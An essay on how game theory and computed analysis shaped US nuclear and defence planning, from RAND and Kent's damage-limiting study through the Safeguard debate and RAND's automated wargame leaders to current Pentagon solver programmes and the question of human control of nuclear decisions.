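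Brennan's page count doesn't refute Rapoport's claim, because a theory can raise expectations even if few people use it. The hopes of Williams and of the Pentagon analyst in 1949 support the claim. But RAND gave up its general theory of air warfare in 1951, and Hitch and Dalkey both admitted disappointment with game theory, so some of the people closest to the work had lost those expectations. Green's criticism arguably applies better to systems analysis. The 400,000 calculations could not justify Paxson's choice of damage per dollar, which was a judgement about what mattered in a war.

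The physicist Patrick Blackett, who had organised British operational research during the Second World War, thought game theory's influence had been almost wholly harmful. He argued in 1961 that if the theory were practical, investors and card players would already be using it. Poker professionals now train with solvers, so the lack of early users was a poor guide to what the theory could do, though this doesn't show that it is practical for war.

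In *Prisoners of Reason* (2016), the political theorist S. M. Amadae argued that game theory deeply influenced nuclear strategy. In her account, strategists came to see nuclear rivalry as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed. She linked this reasoning to the shift in American policy during the 1970s from deterrence by mutual destruction towards plans for fighting a nuclear war. But Soviet forces were growing and missiles were becoming more accurate in the same years, which pushed policy in the same direction, so the policy's resemblance to the solution of a game does not show that it came from game theory.

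The founders of game theory didn't base their political views on it. Von Neumann reportedly favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, but O'Neill notes that von Neumann avoided the concepts of game theory when thinking about international affairs. His co-author Oskar Morgenstern criticised American planners for relying on forces that a first strike could destroy. In 1959 Morgenstern argued that the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union had a retaliatory force that could survive an attack, a view that the wait-or-strike game supports. O'Neill found analogies with parlour games in Morgenstern's political writing, but no models.

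There is little direct evidence that game theory kept the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but fear of destruction, cautious leaders and luck could all explain that. The earlier calculation about repeated crises showed that a long run of peaceful outcomes is compatible with a substantial risk of war. Zagare pointed out in 2018 that von Neumann himself had expected a nuclear war, and attributed the mistake to wrong assumptions about the two sides' preferences.

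RAND's most plausible contribution to peace was indirect. Its analysts helped persuade the Air Force that bombers needed to survive an attack, which reduced the Soviet incentive to strike first. The basing study made that case with almost no game theory. Schelling's paper on Berlin drew more on game theory, but it was about how to use the risk of nuclear war as a threat, and there is no good way to tell whether that advice made war less likely.

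## Computed advice on nuclear forces, from damage limiting to automated wargames

Glenn Kent's damage-limiting study calculated what the United States would have to spend to keep a given share of its people alive in a nuclear war, and what the Soviet Union would have to spend to undo the gain. O'Neill called the study game theory's most solid contribution to nuclear policy, although it did not solve a game. Such calculations reached officials far more directly than equilibria did. In 1969, when President Nixon proposed a missile defence, experts argued publicly over one of them, and in the 1980s the Pentagon paid RAND to automate the decisions of Soviet and American leaders in wargames.

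### The price of survival

Kent was an Air Force brigadier general working for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. According to Kent's RAND memoir, he refused to work with a group that planned to examine 18 issues at once, and Brown told him to do his own study of how to limit damage from a Soviet attack. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Damage Limiting* (1964) gave the first results in January. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) followed in September, using data from the armed services and the civil defence office.

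The United States could save lives with fallout shelters, missile defence, bomber defence, submarine hunting, or missiles that destroyed Soviet weapons before launch. To compare these, Kent's team asked how much each would cost to offset another thousand pounds of Soviet missile payload. Weight was convenient because the damage from n warheads of yield Y and their total weight both grow roughly in line with nY^(2/3). The team then shifted money towards the cheapest option until the next dollar would save the same number of lives on every option. Kent recalled drawing a graph for each option and measuring its slope with a ruler.

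Against one projected Soviet force, keeping 70% of Americans alive would cost $28 billion. The best division was $12.8 billion for missile defence, $5.2 billion for fallout shelters and about $6 billion for missiles aimed at Soviet forces. Most of the rest went to bomber defence. Fallout shelters came first because they alone would save 20% to 30% of the population in a wide range of attacks. Blast shelters could save about as many lives per dollar as missile defence if nearly everyone reached them. Kent left them out largely because they would not protect factories, so the "optimum" depended partly on a decision to count industry as well as people.

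The team assumed that Soviet planners would know where the defences were and would aim to kill as many people as possible. It also let the Soviets choose the size of their missiles. Under the study's cost formula, $12 billion would buy about 310 missiles carrying 30,000 pounds each, or about 590 carrying 6,000 pounds. The larger missiles could deliver more than twice as much in a first strike, but there would be fewer of them for the United States to hit. After an attack by 1,000 American warheads, the larger missiles would have about 400,000 pounds of usable payload left and the smaller ones about 700,000. American missiles could therefore lead the Soviets to choose a force with a weaker first strike, even if the American missiles were never fired.

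This calculation found the best Soviet reply to a given American force within a given Soviet budget. An equilibrium would also have required a reason for the Soviets to choose that budget, and that reason would depend on what they wanted from their weapons. Kent's team left that question out and asked what would happen if the Soviets were determined to restore the damage they could inflict.

One advantage of the method was that officials could check the reasoning. An Air Force general wanted two missiles for every Soviet silo and insisted that each had a 90% chance of destroying its target. Kent replied that the second missile would then raise the chance of destroying a silo by only 9 percentage points, because the first would usually have destroyed it already. With Kent's own estimate of 60%, the second would add 24 points. By Kent's account, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force,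 had opened the meeting by saying he intended to demote Kent, but LeMay saw the contradiction in the general's position and dropped the matter.

### What McNamara did with the ratios

The most important result was how many dollars the United States needed to spend to offset each dollar of Soviet spending. Kent gave two sets of figures, one from the published study and a revised set that he said his team had shown to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara.

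| Share of Americans surviving | Published ratio | Revised ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8 | About 2 |
| 90% | 1.7 | About 6 |

At a ratio of 0.8, the United States could hold survival at 70% for less than the Soviets spent trying to lower it, but at a ratio of 2 it would have to spend more than they did. More than 40 years later, Kent explained the revision by saying that the published figures had used the official rouble exchange rate. That explanation does not fit the September study, which priced Soviet weapons in dollars, as if American manufacturers had built them. Assumptions about Soviet competence could have made as much difference as the revision. In the January study, placing one Soviet missile at each site instead of three made it two to three times as expensive for the United States to offset additional Soviet spending.

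The two accounts also draw different conclusions. The September study's summary judged that the United States could limit damage significantly "within reasonable costs". The editors of Kent's memoir report the opposite main conclusion, that the Soviets could overwhelm any such investment for less money. The published ratios support the editors only if the goal is to save more than about 75% of the population.

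McNamara was pessimistic. Kent remembered him saying that the United States would probably not win this race, and that critics would point to 60 million dead even if 70% of Americans survived. McNamara wrote in a Department of Defense memorandum of December 1964, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, that the Soviets could prevent the United States from assuring the survival of more than about 80% of its people, apparently at much less extra cost to themselves. He noted that American missiles would limit damage best if the Soviets waited an hour or more before attacking cities. He wrote that analysis could focus the issue of how far to insure against such uncertainties, but that "no mechanical rule can substitute for such judgment".

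General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, drew the opposite lesson from the recent studies. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, he argued that a balanced force needed missile defence, since the United States already had strong offensive forces and bomber defences. He wanted about $200 million to prepare for production of the Nike-X defence system, and 1,200 Minuteman missiles instead of the 1,000 McNamara proposed. Kent's method could not settle this dispute because it showed only how to divide a budget. The January study had called the size of the budget "a matter of judgment".

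McNamara held the Minuteman force at 1,000 and, according to the State Department, kept advising President Johnson against deploying Nike-X. He also proposed a treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences, which Kent's team had not included among its options. By the team's figures, the United States could cancel out $10 of Soviet spending on missile defence with about $7 of new missiles, so both countries could save money by agreeing to leave their cities undefended. The two countries signed such a treaty in 1972.

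Kent's study probably influenced this change, but more slowly than he remembered. He wrote that limiting damage had disappeared from the stated objectives by the end of 1964, but McNamara's December memorandum still lists it as an objective, after deterrence.

Kent's ratios also had a limit. They gave the cost of a Soviet response, but did not cover how many missiles the Soviets would build for other reasons. The memorandum projected 410 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970. The Soviets had about 1,300 by then, although the United States had built no nationwide missile defence for them to overcome. McGuire (1967), in *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, thought that even if both sides' forces were known, the outcome of a war might vary by a factor of two or three, depending on which targets each side attacked and what it held back.

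### Safeguard and the missing Minutemen

In 1967 McNamara gave in to political pressure and announced a light missile defence, officially against China. Nixon redirected it in March 1969 towards protecting Minuteman silos and renamed it Safeguard. Its supporters argued that the Soviets' large SS-9 missiles would soon be able to destroy most of the Minuteman force in a surprise attack.

George Rathjens of MIT, who opposed Safeguard, calculated that about a quarter of the Minutemen would survive such an attack without it. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's bomber-basing study, put the figure at about 5%. They disagreed over the size of the Soviet warheads, the strength of the silos and whether the Soviets could replace missiles that failed.

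The formula in Kent's September study shows how much these inputs matter. The probability that a silo survives one warhead that reaches it is

P = 0.5^(L²/CEP²)

where L is the distance at which the explosion destroys the silo and CEP is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. L grows with the cube root of the yield. Suppose that 500 Soviet missiles attack 1,000 silos, that 80% of the missiles work, and that a one-megaton warhead has a 62.5% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. A five-megaton warhead then has a 94% chance.

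| Soviet attack | Silos surviving |
|---|---|
| Four one-megaton warheads on each missile | 250 |
| Three five-megaton warheads on each missile | 153 |
| The same, with other missiles replacing those that fail | 46 |

These round numbers are illustrative, but they show that changing the inputs alone can turn Rathjens's result into Wohlstetter's. A more powerful solver would not have helped, because neither man had trouble computing the answer. Some of the inputs were secret, so the public could not check them. Both calculations also relied on a forecast of more than 400 SS-9s, but the Soviets stopped at about 300.

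The survival figure also mattered less than the argument over it suggested. The Federation of American Scientists, itself a critic of missile defence, pointed out that Safeguard's opponents had conceded in testimony that Minuteman would eventually become vulnerable if the Soviets built enough missiles for the purpose. Their main objection was that Safeguard depended on a few large, expensive radars, which the Soviets could attack first. If so, Safeguard could be a poor purchase even if Wohlstetter was right about the danger. The Senate split 50–50 on the crucial vote in August 1969, and the programme went ahead.

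### An inquiry into the analysis

That November, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' conduct. The society appointed a committee, whose report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. The committee largely upheld Wohlstetter's complaints and found that his opponents' analyses had often been misleading or factually wrong. It took no position on whether to build Safeguard.

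Five of the society's 12 council members objected to its acting like a court. Rathjens and two fellow opponents, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, had declined to take part and regarded the disputed calculation as a side issue. The inquiry also began with a complaint from one side, so the other side's work received closer scrutiny for errors. These are good reasons not to treat the report as a verdict on Safeguard, but they don't correct a faulty estimate of how many silos would survive.

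The committee also wrote guidelines for analysts, asking them to make their assumptions explicit and to distinguish analysis from advocacy. Wagner (1972) viewed them favourably in *Commentary on ORSA Guidelines*. *Reflections on the ORSA Guidelines*, a response consisting of a story, a poem and a commentary, objected that an analyst could follow them and still behave inhumanely. In 1973 GAO reprinted the guidelines in a review of the Pentagon's models and used the missile-defence debate to show why analysts should disclose assumptions and uncertainties.

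A later retrospective, *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, called the debate salutary, partly because it was the first to explore the technical arguments for such a decision fully in public. That openness allowed Wohlstetter to trace the disagreement to particular inputs, which nobody outside the Pentagon could have done if it had given Congress only a survival percentage. The United States eventually completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of operation. Fear for the Minuteman force later led to the MX shelter plan.

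### RAND's automated leaders

Kent's team and the Safeguard analysts had all decided in advance how the Soviets would attack. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, had broader worries about strategic analysis. Wargames with human players captured the politics of a crisis, but nobody could repeat one under controlled conditions. Mathematical models gave repeatable results but left out most of the politics.

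*The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) described a wargame in which computer models replaced the human teams, while another model calculated what happened to the forces. The finished software, the RAND Strategy Assessment System, could simulate a war from a regional crisis through conventional fighting to a general nuclear exchange. People could play either side or leave both to the computer.

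A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and its allies, and a Blue Agent for the United States and NATO. Other rules governed countries such as France or Poland, which might refuse to cooperate.

1. The force model moved units and calculated losses until something important happened, such as a breakthrough at the front or a nuclear explosion.
2. That event alerted the model of the national leader, which assessed the situation and the opponent's probable intentions.
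3. The leader model compared the available strategies. It could run the simulation forward to see where one might lead, using its own, possibly mistaken, assumptions about the opponent.
4. It chose a strategy, and lower-level models turned this into orders for the forces.

RAND called the sets of rules for these orders "analytic war plans". Each had branches for different circumstances. Under such a plan, for example, Red might continue its advance unless NATO used nuclear weapons, in which case it would pause, retaliate or escalate depending on how the war was going.

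RAND's analysts wrote rules for the adversary's behaviour, whereas a solver works out the adversary's moves from the payoffs. Their system could therefore represent a leader who misread the situation or valued something unusual, but there was no guarantee that a recommended plan would work against a cleverer opponent. Because the rules were readable, an analyst could find the one that made Red launch a nuclear strike and ask a specialist on the Soviet Union whether it was plausible.

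### Several Ivans

Specialists disagreed about how Soviet leaders would behave, so RAND built more than one simulated version of them. The staff called the simulated Soviet leaders Ivans and the American ones Sams. One Ivan was relatively willing to take risks, while another was more cautious and more worried about nuclear war. With two Ivans and two Sams, analysts could play each scenario in four combinations.

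Suppose NATO planned to fire a few nuclear weapons as a warning if its conventional defence collapsed. The cautious Ivan might stop his advance, while the adventurous one might see the small number as weakness and fire back. With only one of these models, the plan would have looked either sound or disastrous. Using both showed that its success depended on the Soviet leader's temperament, which no one could determine from intelligence about Soviet weapons. Paul Davis, who directed the centre, later developed the same idea into exploratory analysis.

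In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (1989), Davis reported that writing precise rules could itself change how analysts thought about escalation. His example was flexible response, NATO's policy of meeting an attack with conventional forces at first and nuclear weapons if necessary. To write a rule for Red, analysts had to decide what a Soviet leader would conclude from a limited nuclear strike, a step they could skip when discussing "sending a signal" in general terms.

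His other example concerned a conventional war in central Europe. Most combat simulations followed a fixed script for the Soviet offensive, stored among the input data where few users would think to question it. When Davis and his colleagues varied the Soviet strategy, they found that it critically affected the results. A study that compared NATO forces using only one script could therefore recommend the wrong purchase, even with an excellent model of the fighting.

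American analysts wrote all the Ivans, so any belief they shared would appear in every version, no matter how many wars the computer ran. No one could test the leader models against a real nuclear war. Bennett and Davis (1984) also acknowledged in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that learning to combine people and machines effectively was a challenge.

Andrew Marshall's office in the Pentagon supported the work, and military colleges used the system for teaching and research. The system's main contribution was to make analysts state what they expected each side to do and then try the alternatives. It did not lead to a decision as clear as McNamara's on missile defence.

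Interest in the automated leaders faded after the Soviet Union collapsed. RAND kept the force model and developed it in the 1990s into the Joint Integrated Contingency Model, which simulates regional wars and now appears in the Air Force's WarMatrix design. The newer model did not include the Ivans and Sams, so its users had to decide what each side's leaders would do.

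## What defence programmes are building and how their advice is checked

RAND's automated leaders followed rules that analysts wrote. Since 2018 the Pentagon has also paid for software that works out both sides' moves by solving a game. Most public evidence about this software comes from contract notices and briefings, which describe what officials want in far more detail than what the software can do.

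### From poker to the Army

In early 2018, a year after Libratus beat the poker professionals, Sandholm founded a company called Strategy Robot to adapt his laboratory's methods for government wargames and planning, according to the WIRED report excerpted in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*. That August, the company received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million. iHLS's *New Poker Partner for US Military* reports that it had at least one other government contract, but that Sandholm declined to discuss the projects. The size of the Army contract indicates strong interest but is not evidence that the product worked.

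According to Quartz, Sandholm ended a 2018 talk on Libratus with a slide that listed wargaming, "force planning & acquisition", and planning at the strategic, operative and tactical levels as possible uses. The Army Research Office was giving his university laboratory more than $100,000 a year. Purush Iyer, who managed that research, told Quartz that it might help policymakers through geopolitical crises, and that with a limited budget "we want the maximum punishment for the adversary". Maximum punishment is a reasonable aim for air defence, but in the wait-or-strike game it is close to the scoring rule that led a zero-sum solver to recommend nuclear attack.

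Iyer also mentioned "defense posturing" as an application in the U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* (2019). The article followed the success of Pluribus, Sandholm's program for six-player poker. The Army acknowledged that Pluribus had no theoretical guarantee of success. In 2023 the Defense Department gave Sandholm a fellowship worth $3 million over five years. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DOD Selects Sandholm for Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellows*, the fellowship is for basic research that will help the department plan against intelligent adversaries at all three levels.

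### Searching for imbalance

DARPA has completed two programmes in this field. SI3-CMD, the programme on *Serial Interactions in Imperfect Information Games*, tried to extend game solving to problems with several players, deception, random outcomes and resources that a commander can divide in any proportion. In its summary, DARPA promised to assess how well the new techniques worked for military purposes, but gave no results.

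The other programme, Gamebreaker, was more relevant to force structure. DARPA called a game balanced if two equally skilled players would each win about half the time. Researchers were to use AI to find which capabilities, tactics or rule changes most upset that balance. They would work with commercial video games because good enough simulators of future warfare did not yet exist. A planner could compare weapons in the same way, by adding each one to a simulated war, training programs to play the new version, and measuring the change in the win rate.

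Game companies want balance because it keeps players interested, but DARPA wrote that military investment aims to "maximize imbalance", or to restore equilibrium when an adversary is seeking an advantage. The difference between those two aims matters in nuclear planning because, in the wait-or-strike game, a search for the greatest imbalance would favour accurate missiles over submarines, even though missiles make the rival quicker to strike and submarines make it slower.

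### The call for an equilibrium engine

The Pentagon made the clearest request for a solver in May 2026. The call came from its Strategic Capabilities Office, according to *Game-Theoretic AI Engine for Military Wargaming and COA Generation*, published by the Department of War (an older name that the Defense Department now also uses). Small companies had until 24 June to apply, and they needed to have a mature prototype already, with measured results against expert human teams.

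The engine must learn by playing both sides in detailed simulations, "without requiring a priori assumptions about adversary tactics" (quoted by G2Xchange). A zero-sum solver can meet that condition because it works out the enemy's tactics itself. To do so, it assumes that the enemy wants exactly the opposite of what the planner wants, which is a much stronger assumption than any about tactics.

The department also wants an "anytime" program, which has a usable strategy whenever the user stops it and a better one the longer it runs. Regret matching nearly fits this description, but its strategy can get worse along the way even though the guaranteed limit on its error improves with time. In the two-target game, the defender's average strategy happens to be exactly right after two rounds but has an exploitability of 0.19 after eight. A program could keep the best strategy it has found so far,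 but it would have to measure exploitability, which nobody can do exactly in a large wargame.

Speed will be a problem too. Under the call, the software should run on one workstation or a small cluster, without large banks of graphics processors. If a simulator runs 10,000 times faster than real time, a one-day battle takes 8.6 seconds. A million battles, which is not many for self-play, would take one copy of the simulator 100 days.

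One answer is to replace the simulator with a reduced-order model, which approximates a detailed simulation with far less calculation. DARPA's *Improving Battle Planning through AI* asks companies for such models to score courses of action quickly. The solver could then exploit errors in both the approximation and the simulation it is based on. Planners can catch some of the approximation's errors by running the chosen plan in the full simulator.

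### Swarms, tactical options and other countries

Several other programmes serve tactical planning. DARPA's Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD), a two-year effort begun in 2026, combines game theory with simulation and live sensor data. DARPA wants it to give commanders a set of distinct strategies instead of a single optimum, partly so that an adversary can't predict which one they will use. An earlier DARPA planning project, SCEPTER, was modelled on chess engines. Its manager, Aaron Kofford, told Breaking Defense that the program would be "a tool for humans", much as a chess engine helps a player analyse a game.

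A call that opened in July 2026 seeks software for a swarm of at least 200 drones. According to the contracting site Sweetspot (2026), the software must compute game-theoretic courses of action for both sides and encode the commander's intent as a formal utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. A commander who orders the swarm to find a ship but avoid losses would, in effect, have to decide how many drones they would accept losing to find it.

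Australian work is at an earlier stage. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, in the Australian Army's journal, proposes a framework for teams of soldiers and machines. It criticises programs for chess, Go and poker for assuming pure competition, and argues that armies also need cooperation among teammates. In China, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences beat human teams 7–1 in a computer wargaming contest in 2017, according to the analyst Elsa Kania. The score is evidence of skill at that game, but does not establish whether Chinese commanders use such programs to plan operations.

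### WarMatrix and force design

WarMatrix is the programme most directly concerned with what to buy. In November 2025 the Department of the Air Force asked companies what they could offer, in a document titled *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design*. It wanted adversaries trained by reinforcement learning, simulations up to 10,000 times faster than real time, and comparisons of cost and risk across thousands of scenarios, among other capabilities. In April 2026 the department announced that it did not intend to follow this with a request for proposals.

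By then the Air Force had used its own version, WarMatrix, in a two-week wargame in March with more than 150 participants. The game ran for just over six moves, each representing 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports that the game gave the service's leaders insights on force design, and that human judgement remained central.

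In its August briefing, the U.S. Air Force claimed that WarMatrix had cut the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70% to 80%, and promised "confident investment and operational decisions at speed". The saving is useful because older wargames took 12 to 18 months and usually ran once. Heckmann reported that Lawhead jokingly called this a "'Monte Carlo' of one", meaning a random experiment with a single trial. But the time saving does not show that the system's advice is accurate, and the briefing reports no comparison between that advice and an independent result.

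The solver may also be the least developed part. The briefing describes a first version that stores data on 22,000 platforms, checks whether plans are physically feasible, and calculates the outcomes of engagements. It lists AI generation of courses of action separately, as a line of development on a roadmap that runs to 2032. The Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office, which reviews the services' budgets, is on a list of interested organisations. Its decision on a next-generation wargame was still "TBD", so it can't be counted as a user.

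| Programme | Use described in public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy Robot's Army contract | Wargames and planning | Awarded in 2018 for two years |
| SI3-CMD | Tactical, operational and strategic decisions | Complete |
| Gamebreaker | Tactics and choice of capabilities | Complete |
| Sandholm's fellowship | Research for planning at all levels | Awarded in 2023 for five years |
| Equilibrium engine | Courses of action | Applications closed in June 2026 |
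| DISCORD | Tactical options | Soliciting proposals in 2026 |
| Drone swarm | Tactical courses of action | Applications closed in August 2026 |
| WarMatrix | Courses of action and force structure | First used in March 2026 |

### Deterrence without a solver

None of the public documents on these programmes describes a solver advising on nuclear deterrence, though secret work may exist. The word "strategic" appears in several of them, but it can refer to the conduct of a whole war as well as to nuclear weapons. The WarMatrix briefing's list of interested organisations does not include US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

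Deterrence planners also commission other kinds of analysis. In *Who will we—and they—be on Day 30 or Day 1000 in deterrence?*, written for the Pentagon's Strategic Multilayer Assessment office, Wright (2025) examines how rivals change as they respond to one another. Wright argues that the possible futures quickly become too numerous to analyse, and looks instead for regularities in human decisions, such as people's tendency to predict their own future choices badly. A solver would have trouble accounting for this tendency, because it normally assumes that each player knows today what it will want later.

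Game theory still reaches policymakers through small models that analysts build by hand. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China to build AI with general human-level abilities as a series of games, and compares it with the early nuclear rivalry. In the first game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Decisive new weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Adding shared dangers to the games, such as misuse or loss of control of AI, can create conditions for cooperation.

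A version with made-up payoffs shows how much depends on the last step.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sabotage is better for each side whatever the other does. Suppose that any sabotage also raises the risk of a disaster, with an expected loss of 2 for each side. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then worth 2 instead of 4, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage remains an equilibrium, and a state should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will sabotage it is below one half. If the expected loss were 0.9, sabotage would still be the better choice whatever the other side did. Nobody can measure that loss closely enough to know which of these two situations the countries are in.

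Repetition often makes cooperation easier, so Root's opposite finding on repeated play must depend on particular features of the model. A reader can question those features because Root sets out the games one by one. That would be much harder with a payoff table produced by millions of simulated battles.

### What a win over a red team proves

The most important test in the May 2026 call is whether the engine can defeat experienced red teams, people who play the enemy. This is a demanding test of play because someone who has spent a career studying an adversary's tactics may find a weakness that self-play missed. Self-play missed such a weakness in KataGo.

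But the red team plays inside the same simulator as the engine. If the simulator wrongly assumes that a guard always stops an attack, no red team can exploit the mistake, however many games it plays. It also cannot attack a target that the programmers left out.

The number of games matters too. An engine only as good as the red team would win at least 15 games out of 20 about 2% of the time, so a 15–5 result would be fairly strong evidence that the engine was better. At the pace of the March wargame, 20 games would take 40 weeks, but with fewer games, luck might largely decide whether the engine meets the paramount criterion.

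The people on the red team also vary. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) reviewed the Pentagon's wargaming and found that none of the five services it covered had standard education or qualifications for wargamers. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have since adopted some. As of December 2025, the Army and Marine Corps had given GAO no update on their plans, which include training for red-team players. Seven of GAO's ten recommendations remained open, including one on sharing wargame data between organisations.

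For deterrence, judging programs by how often they win could favour one that does more harm to its own side. In the crisis game, if the red team yields 80% of the time, a program that always stands firm would win four games out of five, but the fifth would end in war. A program that always yielded would never win, but its average loss would be smaller.

### Validating the simulator

The Pentagon has separate rules for checking simulators. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) requires three steps. Verification checks that the software matches its developers' description. Validation measures how accurately it represents the real world for a particular purpose. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is acceptable for that purpose.

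Accrediting a model only for a specific purpose is a valuable safeguard. If an air-combat simulator were accredited for comparing two missiles, planners would need a new accreditation decision before using it to choose between missiles and submarines. The rules also require a written record of the model's assumptions, limitations and risks, and more thorough checks where the consequences are greater.

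Validators need something to compare a model with, such as test results for a radar or an interceptor. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers models used in such tests. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office that oversees this testing to cut its workforce and drop any functions not required by law. GAO (2026) examined how the changes affected the office's oversight of major weapons programmes.

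The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on how American simulations represent foreign forces and capabilities, but nobody has the equivalent job for foreign intentions. An official could therefore insist on the correct range of a Chinese missile, while whoever built the game might choose the number for how much Beijing would risk to win a crisis. It's hard to see how an agency could validate such a number, but it could at least require analysts to show where it came from and how much it can change before the advice changes.

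Each service also has the final say on how simulations represent its own forces. It knows its own equipment best, but it has an interest in making that equipment look good.

### Analysis that protects the existing force

GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) found that this interest had shaped the Pentagon's analysis for years. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted an objective way to judge, for example, whether the Navy's request for ships was a better use of money than the Air Force's request for fighters. In 2002 the department set up a process that gave every service the same scenarios and data to start from.

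The common starting point proved too cumbersome to maintain. The most detailed product, an estimate of every unit needed for one conflict, took one to two years to build and approve. The cost-assessment office stopped making these estimates in 2012, and by September 2018 the services had none for any of the threats they were planning against. A fast solver would have saved little time, because the delay came from collecting the inputs and getting everyone to agree on them.

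Officials told GAO that the services made sure the scenarios included their favoured forces. The services were also reluctant to carry out or share studies that might put those forces at risk. All four services tended to assume that their units would be ready for war, although GAO had found persistent problems with readiness.

An assumption like that can change how much a purchase is worth. In the two-target game, a second guard who is always on duty saves 0.75. If the second guard is on duty only half the time, the saving is about 0.38 when the attacker can't tell which days are guarded, and zero when the attacker can tell and can wait for a day when the guard is absent.

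GAO also found a case where analysis worked well. For its 2019 budget request, the Air Force compared different rates of buying F-35 fighters with spending on munitions and the defence of its bases. It found it could reduce risk by holding F-35 purchases steady instead of increasing them, and spending the savings on building up its munitions stocks. The analysis needed no new algorithm, but senior leaders had to order studies of this kind. The department replied to GAO that the services routinely varied their assumptions in internal work, and that the process had suffered from poor implementation.

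The Pentagon set up an Analysis Working Group in 2021. In a February 2022 memorandum, it told the services to offer leaders several options, highlight key assumptions, and test how results change if new technology performs better or worse than expected. The memorandum also gave the group broad authority to assess studies independently. GAO has closed all three of its recommendations as implemented, but warned that keeping the data current would take sustained attention. The memorandum lists "threat capabilities and intent" among the data that studies should share. A common estimate of intent would make studies easier to compare, but an error in it would skew all of them in the same way.

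### Whether a commander can follow the reasoning

The May 2026 call requires strategies made of modules that fit military doctrine, so that commanders can understand why a strategy is recommended. But a solver restricted to familiar modules can't recommend an unfamiliar move. If the modelled enemy is restricted in the same way, the plan may include no response to unfamiliar moves by a real enemy.

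Mixed strategies are particularly hard to understand because the reason for them is indirect. A commander might think the 3-to-1 odds in the two-target game simply reflect the targets' values, when they are chosen to leave the attacker indifferent between the targets. The analyst could reveal this misunderstanding by asking what happens when the first target becomes more valuable. The commander would probably expect more attacks on it, but the correct answer is fewer.

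Researchers could use questions like this to test an explanation by showing commanders a recommendation and its explanation, changing one fact, and asking them to predict the new advice. Asking commanders whether they trust the system is easier, but a fluent explanation could raise their trust without improving their predictions. In Wang and colleagues' poker experiment, short rules distilled from a solver improved the language models' choices, but commanders might respond to such rules differently.

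WarMatrix keeps records that let analysts trace a result back through the events of a simulated battle. Analysts can use these records to explain why a squadron was lost, but to explain why the solver sent it into that battle, they also need to see the other possible moves and the enemy's best reply to each. In a small game these fit in a table, but in a campaign with thousands of units an analyst would have to choose which ones to show, and that choice could influence the commander's decision.

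### Human control of nuclear weapons

American policy on AI and nuclear weapons mostly concerns the decision to use them. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In a policy statement in the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress said that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. The United States and China reached a broader understanding in November 2024 that humans should keep control.

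None of these commitments forbids a program from giving advice. The 2022 review's requirement for a person in the loop presumably applies to a solver that advises a president during a crisis, since it covers "informing" decisions, but that person could have only a few minutes to accept or reject the solver's recommendation. The review does not require anyone to tell the president whose payoffs the solver used, or whether the game had more than one equilibrium. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require this either, since it covers weapons that select and attack targets, not software that recommends plans.

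These rules apply even less to procurement. A study that recommends more accurate missiles informs a budget rather than a decision to launch, so it has to meet only the ordinary requirements for models and purchases. Those requirements don't include assessing how the missiles would change a rival's reasons to strike first.
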